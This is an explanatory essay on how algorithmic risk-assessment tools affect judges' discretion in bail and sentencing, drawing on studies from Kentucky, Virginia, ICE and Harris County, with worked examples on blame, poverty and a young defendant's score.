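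The estimates for individual judges are too noisy for these comparisons to isolate the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues call a judge "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the tool is below 90%, so the group may include some judges who probably did worse. Overall, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. The differences between judges also persisted. If a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's, the rate in their later cases averaged about 0.7 points above it.

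The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the tool ignored. When Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only the tool's inputs, the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people without a phone number or with an out-of-state address, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. But they more often released people accused of violence against an adult, a charge that did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic facts such as race.

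The weaker judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably fall. The judges may have overestimated the risk or worried about headlines, especially if they faced an election.

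The better judges' results may also be due to the conditions they set for release. They more often required drug and alcohol measures or pretrial supervision. If these conditions prevented some arrests or missed court dates, the judges may have changed defendants' behaviour instead of predicting it more accurately. That would still be a good use of discretion, but it would look like greater accuracy in a comparison of predictions.

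If the city had required judges to follow its tool, while keeping each judge's release rate the same, misconduct would probably have fallen, but the court would have lost any benefit from the best judges' departures. Exempting those judges would have been difficult because the estimates do not reliably identify them.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

All three studies evaluate judges' decisions mainly by how accurately they predict behaviour. This standard is close to the law in the mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges were pursuing other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% did worse. Among defendants with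 the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did. But the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too, so the less accurate ones were probably not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

Even at bail, arrests are an imperfect measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that they reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A judge who made allowances for heavy policing in a defendant's neighbourhood could therefore look inaccurate despite correctly predicting whether the defendant would commit a crime.

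At sentencing, the premise is much weaker, because judges also consider what an offender deserves and whether to show mercy. Suppose a 20-year-old keeps watch during a burglary that a 45-year-old planned. A tool may rate the younger offender as riskier, but a judge who makes the younger offender's sentence shorter has not necessarily made a mistake. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants may be this kind of departure. Angelova and colleagues themselves note that judges' multiple aims at sentencing make it hard to measure how discretion affects accuracy.

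Rambachan's proof makes this problem look even harder, because the test for mistakes requires facts that affect only the judge's estimate of risk. At sentencing, few facts qualify, since the offender's age, record, role in the crime and remorse can all affect what punishment the judge thinks the offender deserves. Sentencing records alone could hardly prove that a judge had misjudged the risk, and nobody can assume that 90% of sentencing judges would do better by following a tool.

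The evidence about irrelevant influences is easier to apply to sentencing. Judges have little reason to punish someone more harshly because of a stranger's crime, whether they care about what the offender deserves or only about risk. Judges also make a prediction whenever they lengthen a sentence because they think the offender is dangerous. That prediction can be wrong even though the sentence has no single correct length.

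## Recommendations, blame and the cost of departing

A judge may think a tool's advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because a mistake is harder to explain when the judge made it against advice. The judge then has as much legal discretion as before, but departing from the advice has become riskier.

Bail judges mostly get blamed for releasing people who then commit crimes, because nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Many American judges have reason to care about such blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, count 29 states that elect their trial judges and two where the legislature appoints and reappoints them. They describe a common belief that voters punish judges for releasing dangerous people but may not notice when judges jail harmless ones.

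A recommendation can change how much blame a judge receives. Albright gives two anecdotes. During New York City's recent bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant out on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

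### A model of blame at bail

Albright turns this idea into a simple model of a judge who must choose between money bail and release without it. The judge compares the expected cost of each option:

Cost of release = p × M

Cost of money bail = q × D

Here p is the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss court or be arrested again, and M is how bad that would be for the judge. Similarly, q is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D is how bad keeping someone in jail is for the judge. The judge sets money bail when p × M is greater than q × D, or equivalently when p is greater than qD/M.

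Suppose half of defendants cannot pay, and a visible failure is four times as bad for the judge as keeping someone in jail. The judge will then require money from anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. If a recommendation to release makes a failure only three times as bad, the threshold rises to about 16.7%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes free without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

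In the model, a recommendation that only informs judges should have no effect on those who already know the risk level, because the recommendation follows automatically from that level. If it also reduces the blame judges face, they should release more of the people it covers and treat everyone else as before.

Albright assumes that judges consider only harm to their reputations, and that money bail fully protects them from it if the defendant pays and then commits a crime. The second assumption is a simplification, because the public can also blame officials for setting bail too low, as the Milwaukee case shows. Judges may also dislike jailing people for reasons unrelated to reputation. Neither point changes the two predictions, but both make it harder to say how large the effect of blame should be.

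### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky was a good place to test these predictions because its judges already had risk levels when the recommendations began in June 2011. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12 yes-or-no questions on the state's checklist. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and no other answer added more than 3. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk and scores from 6 to 13 as moderate.

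The new law made no recommendation for high-risk cases, so Albright used them as the comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The share rose at every score from 0 to 13.

In Kentucky, decisions about high-risk defendants barely changed. Judges there were already told which defendants were high-risk, so the lack of a recommendation probably gave them little new information. In Virginia, by contrast, judges seem to have treated an unticked recommendation box as a warning.

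But the law, which ran to about 150 pages, did much more than introduce recommendations. Under one part, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Albright excluded those offences from the analysis so that a change in who was arrested would not be mistaken for a change in judges' behaviour. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the 50% increase could therefore have come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

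To separate the two, Albright looked at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, defendants just below it were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation was not the only difference between these groups. Those above the cut-off also carried the "high" label and more often had a felony conviction. Both of these differences had existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points, so Albright subtracted it:

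Effect of the recommendation = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

This subtraction is correct only if judges used the risk levels as often before the law as after it. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

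Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low-risk without the label, yet they too became much more likely to avoid money bail.

| Group | Baseline share without money bail | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
| Cases near the cut-off, recommendation alone | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |
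| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

The range for cases near the cut-off looks more precise than it is. It depends on the 80% figure, which is uncertain because it comes partly from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had been using the risk levels in only half of cases, the same formula would put the lower end of the range at about zero.

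The result for misdemeanours does not depend on the 80% figure, so it is better evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions. But the comparison group is weak, because minor cases with no risk factors are very different from high-risk cases, and another part of such a large law could have affected the two groups differently.

### Whether blame explains the change

Albright's results are hard to explain if recommendations only inform judges about risk, but they do not show that blame caused the change. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". This explanation fits the results, but so do at least three others.

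Judges may have been doing what the legislature wanted. Stevenson and Doleac describe release without money bail as the "presumptive default" under the statute, and a judge might follow a default out of respect for the law. Convenience could also have mattered, since even a brief override takes some effort that a tired judge might avoid. The recommendation may also have contained some information. Judges heard the word "moderate" without a percentage, so they could have inferred from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. This explanation fits poorly with the misdemeanour cases, where the judge already knew the risk was low.

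Nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. A more direct test would keep the tool the same and change how much the judge fears a mistake, which is roughly what happens before an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

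A judge does not learn more about a defendant because an election is close, so the change probably came from political pressure. But Stevenson and Doleac note in their brief that judges also tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. For a high-risk defendant, following the tool and looking tough on crime lead to the same decision. The judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid blame, or they may have detained the same people without one. The extra detention achieved little, since pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

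Some evidence from sentencing also suggests that recommendations matter separately from the facts behind them. Albright cites a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined mistakes in calculating the sentences recommended by guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low affected the actual sentences. An arithmetic error contains no information about the offender, so the recommendation must have had an effect of its own. Either fear of blame or anchoring could explain that effect.

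### Why few extra defendants went free

Stevenson and Doleac report that, despite the 50% increase, Kentucky's release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, when it could have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform.

These figures are consistent with Albright's. Albright counted decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail, including those who paid. Before the reform, about twice as many defendants got out of jail as were let off money bail. Many of the judges' new lenient decisions therefore probably went to people who would have found the money anyway, sparing them a financial burden without changing whether they were released.

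The fading is harder to interpret. Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky stopped using the checklist, so they cannot show whether the recommendation kept its influence. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that later changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody monitored whether judges used or rejected the assessments. If so, a judge would have faced almost no consequences for departing from a recommendation to release.

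Judges' responses also varied widely. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did, according to Stevenson and Doleac. The median judge did so for 37%, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. The differences were also geographical. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* argues that where Kentuckians live determines whether they stay in jail, and reports that nearly 60% of cases had money bail.

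Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. It quotes Megan Stevenson, who explained that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. The article names Stevenson as the study's author, but the study appears to be Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, which *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* cites in its discussion of racial disparities in Kentucky.

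The simplest version of the blame model doesn't easily explain the racial difference, because the recommendation gave judges the same excuse for releasing a moderate-risk defendant of either race. If judges used that excuse less for Black defendants, they may have estimated the risk differently, or expected the public to be less forgiving if a Black defendant committed a crime.

Kentucky achieved more when it took the decision away from judges. In a separate study, Albright (2025) found that a programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail reduced total detention time by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests did not rise significantly. The programme covered less serious cases than the 2011 recommendations did, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect this contrast if many judges were overriding the recommendations.

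### When the tool recommends detention

Kentucky's tool could only recommend leniency. A recommendation to detain affects judges differently, because it makes the most visible kind of mistake look worse. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers more personally from a mistake if it went against a recommendation.

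Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well and C the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. Without any fear of blame, a judge should release a defendant whose risk is no higher than:

J / (J + C)

If the tool recommends detention, a failed release has an additional cost, B. The threshold falls to:

J / (J + C + B)

For example, if J is 1 and C is 3, the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 25%. If B is 2, the threshold falls to about 17%. Suppose the judge considers everything, including what the tool's recommendation reveals about the defendant, and puts the risk at 20%. The judge believes release is right but orders detention.

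McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising B never reduces compliance. The extra compliance makes decisions worse on average, because the judge stops acting on useful information that the tool lacks. In some situations, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. The effect tends to be strongest in uncertain cases, where either choice could easily be wrong.

This also makes it harder to study how good overrides are. As B becomes very large, judges in the model depart from the tool only when they are almost certain to be right. Their overrides would then look excellent, and a court might conclude that the system was working well. The harm would be in the cases where a judge knew something important but followed the tool anyway, and the records would count those cases as agreement.

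The claim that blame makes decisions worse depends on the judge and society starting with the same values for J and C. Elected judges may instead start out worrying too much about C, because they can lose their jobs over a failed release. A recommendation to release could then correct an existing distortion, while a recommendation to detain would make it worse.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model also treats blame differently from Albright's. In their formulas, defying a recommendation can increase a judge's costs, but following one never reduces them. When a tool recommends release, the extra cost applies only to jailing someone who would have behaved well. McLaughlin and Spiess note that such mistakes may escape scrutiny because nobody observes them. Their formulas would therefore predict little change in Kentucky, unless the recommendation also protected judges when a release went wrong.

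McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two ways to design a better tool. It could recommend detention less often, because judges are most afraid to reject that recommendation, or it could give no recommendation in borderline cases. In one of their examples, if judges don't fear blame, the best design divides cases equally between "release", "no recommendation" and "detain". Once judges fear blame for rejecting a recommendation to detain, the tool should recommend detention in fewer than a third of cases.

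The second suggestion depends on judges treating the absence of a recommendation as neutral. Virginia's judges apparently did not, but their form omitted recommendations for the highest-risk defendants as well. McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold recommendations only for cases in the middle, where the absence of one should look less like a warning.

### Immigration officers who lost the option to recommend release

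The clearest example of a tool that makes leniency harder comes from immigration detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studies a tool used at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports noncitizens. ICE officers, not judges, made the decisions, and they answered to supervisors.

Until June 2017, ICE's software could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June the agency removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals by two-thirds. The software then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers could still release people, but the share of noncitizens released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

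Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. This would make sense if they mainly feared blame for letting someone go. When detention became the usual recommendation, officers rejected recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

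Hausman's result has the same weakness as the simplest Kentucky estimate. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, so the study cannot separate their effects. Hausman also suggests that ICE's hierarchy may have given the recommendations extra weight. An independent judge would probably respond less strongly. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges overrode more than half of their tool's recommendations to detain.

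Even so, the study shows how an agency can change policy through software. Kentucky's legislature publicly told judges that it wanted more people released without money bail, whereas ICE achieved the opposite by removing an option from a program. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

### When a recommendation gives judges more freedom

A tool can put pressure on judges, but it can also protect them from pressure they already face. Stevenson and Doleac argue in their 2018 brief that a low risk score could give judges "political cover" to be lenient when they already want to be. For example, a judge may think a defendant should go home but expect a hostile headline if anything goes wrong. A recommendation to release lets that judge do what they already wanted to do. The judge has more practical freedom than before, even though they are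 more likely to agree with the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac add that this protection may be particularly valuable when the public or the press is biased against certain defendants. But the Kentucky evidence on race is a reason not to rely on it, because judges seem to have used the recommendation least for some of the defendants who might have needed it most.

In Kentucky, the recommendation's effect faded, and the median judge overrode it most of the time. This also limits the argument about blame, because the effect should have been large and lasting if many judges had wanted to release people and only lacked an excuse. Some judges probably did not believe that the legislature would take the blame, and others may have preferred money bail regardless of politics.

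A recommendation also protects a judge less if the people who control the judge's career dislike the result. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors in that period supported the reform, so a judge who followed a recommendation to release was doing what the governor wanted. The tool was only one part of a much larger reform, so it is impossible to say how much it contributed to the fall in jail populations.

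Whether a recommendation narrows a judge's freedom therefore depends on what it recommends and who has to justify departing from it. In Kentucky, the tool made it safer for judges to release defendants without money bail, which they had been afraid to do, and they could still set money bail with a few words on the phone, so both options were easy to use. At ICE, the tool favoured detention, which was already the safe choice for officers, and an officer who wanted to release someone risked being overruled by a supervisor. If Kentucky had made judges justify every decision to set money bail in writing, its recommendation would have limited them too, but by making it harder to be harsh.

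## The range of reasons a judge considers

A judge who is free to reject a tool's advice may still consider fewer reasons than before. Suppose two judges each give a burglar a year in prison. The first considers only whether the burglar is likely to offend again, while the second also considers how much harm the burglary did and what led to it. Comparing their sentences would show no difference, although the first judge used much less of the discretion the law allows.

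### How a score could crowd out other aims

Sentencing has four traditional aims. Retribution gives offenders the punishment they deserve for a past crime. The other three aim to prevent future crimes. Deterrence discourages people from committing them, incapacitation locks the offender up, and rehabilitation tries to change the offender. These aims often conflict. Someone who kills an abusive relative may deserve a long sentence but pose almost no danger to anyone else, while a habitual shoplifter will very probably reoffend but deserves only a mild punishment.

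According to Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, the US Sentencing Commission had to choose, when it drafted the federal guidelines, between giving offenders the punishment they deserve and controlling crime. It never resolved this conflict, but assumed that pursuing the first aim would help with the second. In a survey cited in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, eight out of ten judges thought sentencing should take into account both blameworthiness and the risk of reoffending.

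A risk score measures only the chance of a new crime, which matters most for incapacitation. When the file contains a number for risk and nothing comparable for desert or mercy, risk may gain weight simply because it is easier to compare and cite. Hildebrandt, writing about legal technology in general, warns of "prioritizing what is countable over what counts". Even a judge who distrusts or rejects the score could spend most of the hearing thinking about risk.

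Supporters of risk tools reply that judges already predict reoffending and that the tools help them do it better, as Collins (2018) reports in *Punishing Risk*. If so, a score replaces a guess and does not change the judge's other reasons. This reply is stronger against the view that courts can avoid prediction altogether than against the worry that risk will crowd out other reasons, because a judge may give risk more weight once it looks like a measurement instead of a hunch.

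In a 2021 paper that predates the interviews with Pennsylvania judges, Pruss argues that tools also change how people think about sentencing itself, and calls this effect "domain distortion". Part of the argument concerns formalism, the view that legal rules and the facts of a case lead to one correct answer. Many legal scholars reject formalism because judges have to interpret the law. Pruss argues that courts adopt formalism without noticing when they use a tool to make sentences more consistent, since the tool gives the same output for the same inputs even when circumstances change.

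Two judges can both accept that an offender has a 50% chance of reoffending and still disagree completely about what to do, because the prediction does not determine the correct sentence. The charge of formalism fits a binding rule much better than a score, and Pruss accepts that its force in practice depends on how much scores influence judges. The modest effects found so far suggest that most judges do not treat sentencing as mechanical.

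Pruss also argues that risk tools blur the line between deciding guilt and choosing a punishment, because they let the risk of a future crime affect the sentence for the present one. Some tools count education or family ties, which don't affect how blameworthy the crime was. A court that lengthens a sentence on that basis is treating crime control as the purpose of punishment, perhaps without anyone having argued for it.

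Pruss answers the obvious objection, that the federal guidelines were mechanical too, by saying that they stayed within sentencing and did not bring in future verdicts. This answer is not entirely convincing, because the guidelines give longer sentences to people with longer criminal records. As Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) note in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, repeated crime suggests both greater blame and greater risk, so a grid that counts it may already contain a prediction. Pruss also concedes that judges could consider reoffending long before these tools existed, and that nobody has measured how much further the tools blur the line.

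The legal scholar Sonja Starr raises a different objection. In a 2014 article quoted by Pruss, she writes that evidence-based sentencing, the use of statistical risk tools to guide sentences, "amounts to overt discrimination based on demographics and socioeconomic status". The problem here is that the tool adds a reason. If a worksheet gives points for unemployment, being poor can count towards a harsher sentence, even if the judge would have considered it irrelevant or a reason for sympathy.

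### Rules, standards and codified justice

The debate about crowding out resembles the older one between rules and standards, and Harris County's consent decree contains both. Its rule requires the county to promptly release most people arrested for misdemeanours on a standard bond, without a magistrate having to weigh anything. For the more serious misdemeanours, the decree sets a standard that lets a magistrate require money only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the person might flee or endanger the public.

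Manchanda and colleagues set out the case for moving towards rules written as simple, public formulas. Anyone can inspect such a formula, test it for bias on thousands of cases and correct it, whereas a judge's reasoning is hidden and appeal courts seldom intervene. A formula can also use more facts than a traditional legal rule. But like any rule, it cannot account for facts nobody thought to include, which matters most when a decision calls for moral judgment.

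Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish "codified justice", which puts standardisation above discretion, from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment. They expect AI to shift courts towards codified justice by changing what people value in a court. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cost is a large part of the reason. Codified justice is relatively cheap, and the companies that sell it have a strong incentive to advertise it as faster and better.

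Re and Solow-Niederman are concerned about "datafication", in which courts rely more on whatever can be recorded as data. Remorse and sincerity are hard to record, so they may come to seem less important. The law itself could then change to suit the tools. For example, Re and Solow-Niederman imagine legislators replacing moral language, such as the "malignant heart" that some murder laws require, with elements that a machine can check.

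In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof argues that turning rules into software makes them harder to change. If courts came to see childhood trauma as an important reason for leniency, judges could start considering it the next day, but someone would have to rebuild any tool that didn't account for it.

These are forecasts, and they describe the shift as a risk that courts can still avoid. The federal guidelines also show that courts can move towards codified justice without AI. Pennsylvania's experience is another reason to doubt the forecasts, since a score is unlikely to displace a judge's other reasons if the judge has never noticed the box on the form.

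### Do judges weigh many reasons without a tool?

A predictive tool can displace only the reasons that judges would otherwise have considered, so it can displace fewer if they already decide on two or three facts. The Harris County study is useful here, although it concerns bail and did not measure the effect of any risk tool.

Manchanda and colleagues studied the decisions that 21 magistrates made in 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025. For each magistrate, they generated every small decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. Several equally accurate trees may use quite different facts, so a single tree could give a misleading picture of what matters to the magistrate. After the researchers removed the decisions that no good tree could explain, about 18% of the total, small trees matched most of the rest.

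Magistrates usually refuse a personal bond, so a tree could match most decisions by always predicting refusal. Balanced accuracy is a better test because it averages a tree's accuracy on refusals with its accuracy on grants. Always predicting refusal would score only 50%, but the tree for one magistrate scored 93%. So the trees reflected real patterns, at least in the cases that remained.

The removed cases are the most relevant to the crowding-out argument. The researchers read the records of 100 of them and traced each to a clerical error, an event outside the county that was missing from the data, or a detail of the case that the database did not record. In one pair, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and was granted a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old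 child, and was refused one. The magistrate said the outcomes differed because of the severity of the violence, which the charge did not show.

Manchanda and colleagues treat all these cases as noise, which makes sense if the goal is to model how magistrates use recorded facts. But the severity of an assault is a good reason for a decision, and removing such cases makes magistrates look more like simple formulas than they are. Before the removal, the best decision tree for the median magistrate matched 78% of decisions. A few recorded facts therefore seem to predict most bail decisions, but in a minority of cases magistrates respond to something that no tool using the same records could consider.

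Even if a decision tree accurately predicts a magistrate's decisions from three facts, it does not show that the magistrate considered only those three. A magistrate who considers ten facts may reach the same decisions as the tree, because the facts tend to go together. For instance, a defendant with several old warrants may also have an unstable address and a history of missed hearings.

The magistrates also relied on different facts. Age was important for all 21 and the number of past warrants for 19. For 12 of them, the 15 most important facts included whether the defendant was African American, though race may partly have stood in for facts missing from the data. One magistrate's decisions depended heavily on gender and homelessness, while another's did not. The models for one pair of magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

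These differences fit the finding that different magistrates gave similar cases the same outcome only about 55% of the time. That is surprisingly low, since two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of bonds at random would agree 71% of the time. The comparison sampled about 1,000 cases for every pair of magistrates, so it may have given a lot of weight to magistrates who heard few cases but had unusual habits. The gap between the 55% and the 76% for a single magistrate is better evidence than either figure alone.

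A bench can consider a wide range of reasons even if each magistrate considers only a few. A tool might make every magistrate look at the same nine facts. A magistrate who used to rely on three could then consider more, but the reasons considered across the bench could become less varied. Whether this would be a loss depends on which reasons disappear, since few people would object to losing, for example, a magistrate's personal rule about homeless defendants.

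Manchanda and colleagues describe an earlier study of bail decisions in the United Kingdom, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton's *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), which also found simple patterns. A small number of cues, applied in a consistent order, could accurately model the decisions. The study used "fast and frugal trees", which check one cue at a time and can stop as soon as one settles the matter. For example, a defendant with a serious enough charge might be refused bail at the first check, so nothing else about them would affect the outcome.

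Both studies make it harder to argue that a score would disrupt wide-ranging deliberation at bail. They are much weaker evidence about sentencing, where hearings are often longer and judges have several legal aims to pursue.

Judges' explanations would not settle whether they consider a narrower range of reasons, either. Pruss describes an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges fictitious cases. The defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant, predicted the judges' decisions better than the case law did, yet the judges' written reasons mentioned only legal principles. After a court adopted a predictive tool, a judge could stop considering remorse but still mention it in every sentencing decision. A judge could also have considered remorse for years without ever writing it down.

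### How risk information changed the meaning of poverty

The best evidence that a risk score can change judges' reasons at sentencing comes from an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. They randomly gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case. The defendant was either relatively poor (a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree). Half of the versions included risk assessment information, which was the same for both defendants. Judges then chose between probation, jail and prison.

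The table shows the probability that judges chose jail or prison, using the figures in Palo Alto University's summary.

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer defendant without the risk information and harsher with it. The average incarceration rate across the two defendants was about 53% either way, so a study that measured only the overall rate would have found no effect.

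Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty has opposite effects on blame and risk. A judge thinking about blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse for selling drugs. A judge who has just read a risk assessment may see the same hard life as a sign that the defendant will do it again. On this account, the judges still considered poverty, but as a reason for the opposite decision.

This is close to what the crowding-out argument predicts, though the experiment did not measure what the judges were thinking. They may have cared about blame as much as before but assumed that the same score meant more danger when the defendant was poor. Skeem and colleagues mention such stereotypes as part of their explanation. If the judges did make that assumption, they misread the score, and risk did not displace the other aims.

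The size of the effect is also uncertain. With about 85 judges per version, each figure could easily be off by 10 points. The reversal is more certain than any single figure, because the gap between the two defendants changed by about 30 points. But the researchers chose a borderline case, where either probation or incarceration was plausible, and a crime that people associate with poverty. They expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges meet the defendant and have a much fuller file.

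### A 19-year-old with a high score

Age creates the same conflict as poverty. Young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends, which makes another crime more likely but is also a reason to blame them less for the last one. The US Supreme Court relied on the view that young people are less to blame when it banned the death penalty for crimes committed under 18, and many states also treat youth as a reason for leniency toward young adults.

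In practice, courts treat age less consistently. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, 40% of which found that older offenders received longer sentences and 57% that they received shorter ones. The pattern was less clear in studies that controlled for other differences between cases. A judge without a risk score therefore won't necessarily treat youth as a reason for mercy.

A score can hide how much of the predicted risk comes from age. Stevenson and Slobogin tried to reconstruct the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from 4,020 cases in Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores, while the current charge and criminal record together explained about 20%. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Some of age's apparent effect may reflect facts missing from the data, such as unemployment, which is more common among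 the young. Age explained only 27% of the variation in the tool's score for general reoffending.

Stevenson and Slobogin use two invented defendants to show how a risk score can mislead a judge. James is 18, faces a charge of marijuana possession, has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. They could plausibly get the same score for violence. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take the label as a judgment of the defendant's character. That might be fair to Carl, but it would condemn James largely for being 18.

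In another invented case, a court is sentencing Daniel, whom two older friends persuaded to help them break into a phone shop at night. He is 19 and unemployed, and has one earlier conviction for shoplifting. The court uses a simple worksheet on which nine points or more counts as high risk.

| Fact | Daniel, aged 19 | Same facts at age 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 points | 0 points |
| Current property offence | 2 points | 2 points |
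| One earlier conviction | 1 point | 1 point |
| Unemployed | 1 point | 1 point |
| **Total** | **10 points (high)** | **4 points (low)** |
| Past offenders with this total who reoffended within three years | 50% | 25% |

About half of past offenders with Daniel's score of 10 points committed another crime within three years. If the tool is accurate, the judge would be wrong to dismiss this, because Daniel belongs to a group that reoffends twice as often as the older group.

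But the score leaves out most of what the judge needs to decide. It does not cover the friends' influence, Daniel's part in the burglary or whether he regrets it. It also does not show whether his next crime would be another burglary or something trivial, whether prison would make that crime more or less likely, or how long the risk will last. Offending usually falls with age, so a long sentence would keep Daniel in prison during years when he was becoming less dangerous anyway.

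A judge can use both the score and Daniel's youth by setting the maximum sentence according to blame and choosing within that limit according to risk. Suppose an adult who played the same part would deserve at most 18 months in prison, and the judge reduces this to 12 because Daniel is young and was following older friends. The high score cannot justify 18 months, because a greater risk does not make the burglary worse, but it can help the judge choose among the sentences up to 12 months. For example, the judge might reject unsupervised probation and require a curfew, frequent meetings with a probation officer and a job programme.

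Daniel's age counts in his favour on blame and against him on risk, which is consistent because these are separate questions. The judge must not raise the 12-month limit by treating the high score as evidence of bad character. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that youth may reasonably increase an offender's predicted risk and reduce their blame, but can never increase their blame.

Some people would go further and say that youth should never make a sentence harsher. Stevenson and Slobogin find some support for this in Supreme Court decisions about intellectual disability and mental illness, though the legal question remains open. On that view, the judge should treat Daniel as if he had scored 4. This would be fairer to him in one sense, but the judge would be relying on a 25% risk estimate that everyone knows is too low. Supporters of this view should probably admit that the court is accepting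 more risk for the sake of fairness, rather than claim that the lower number is more accurate.

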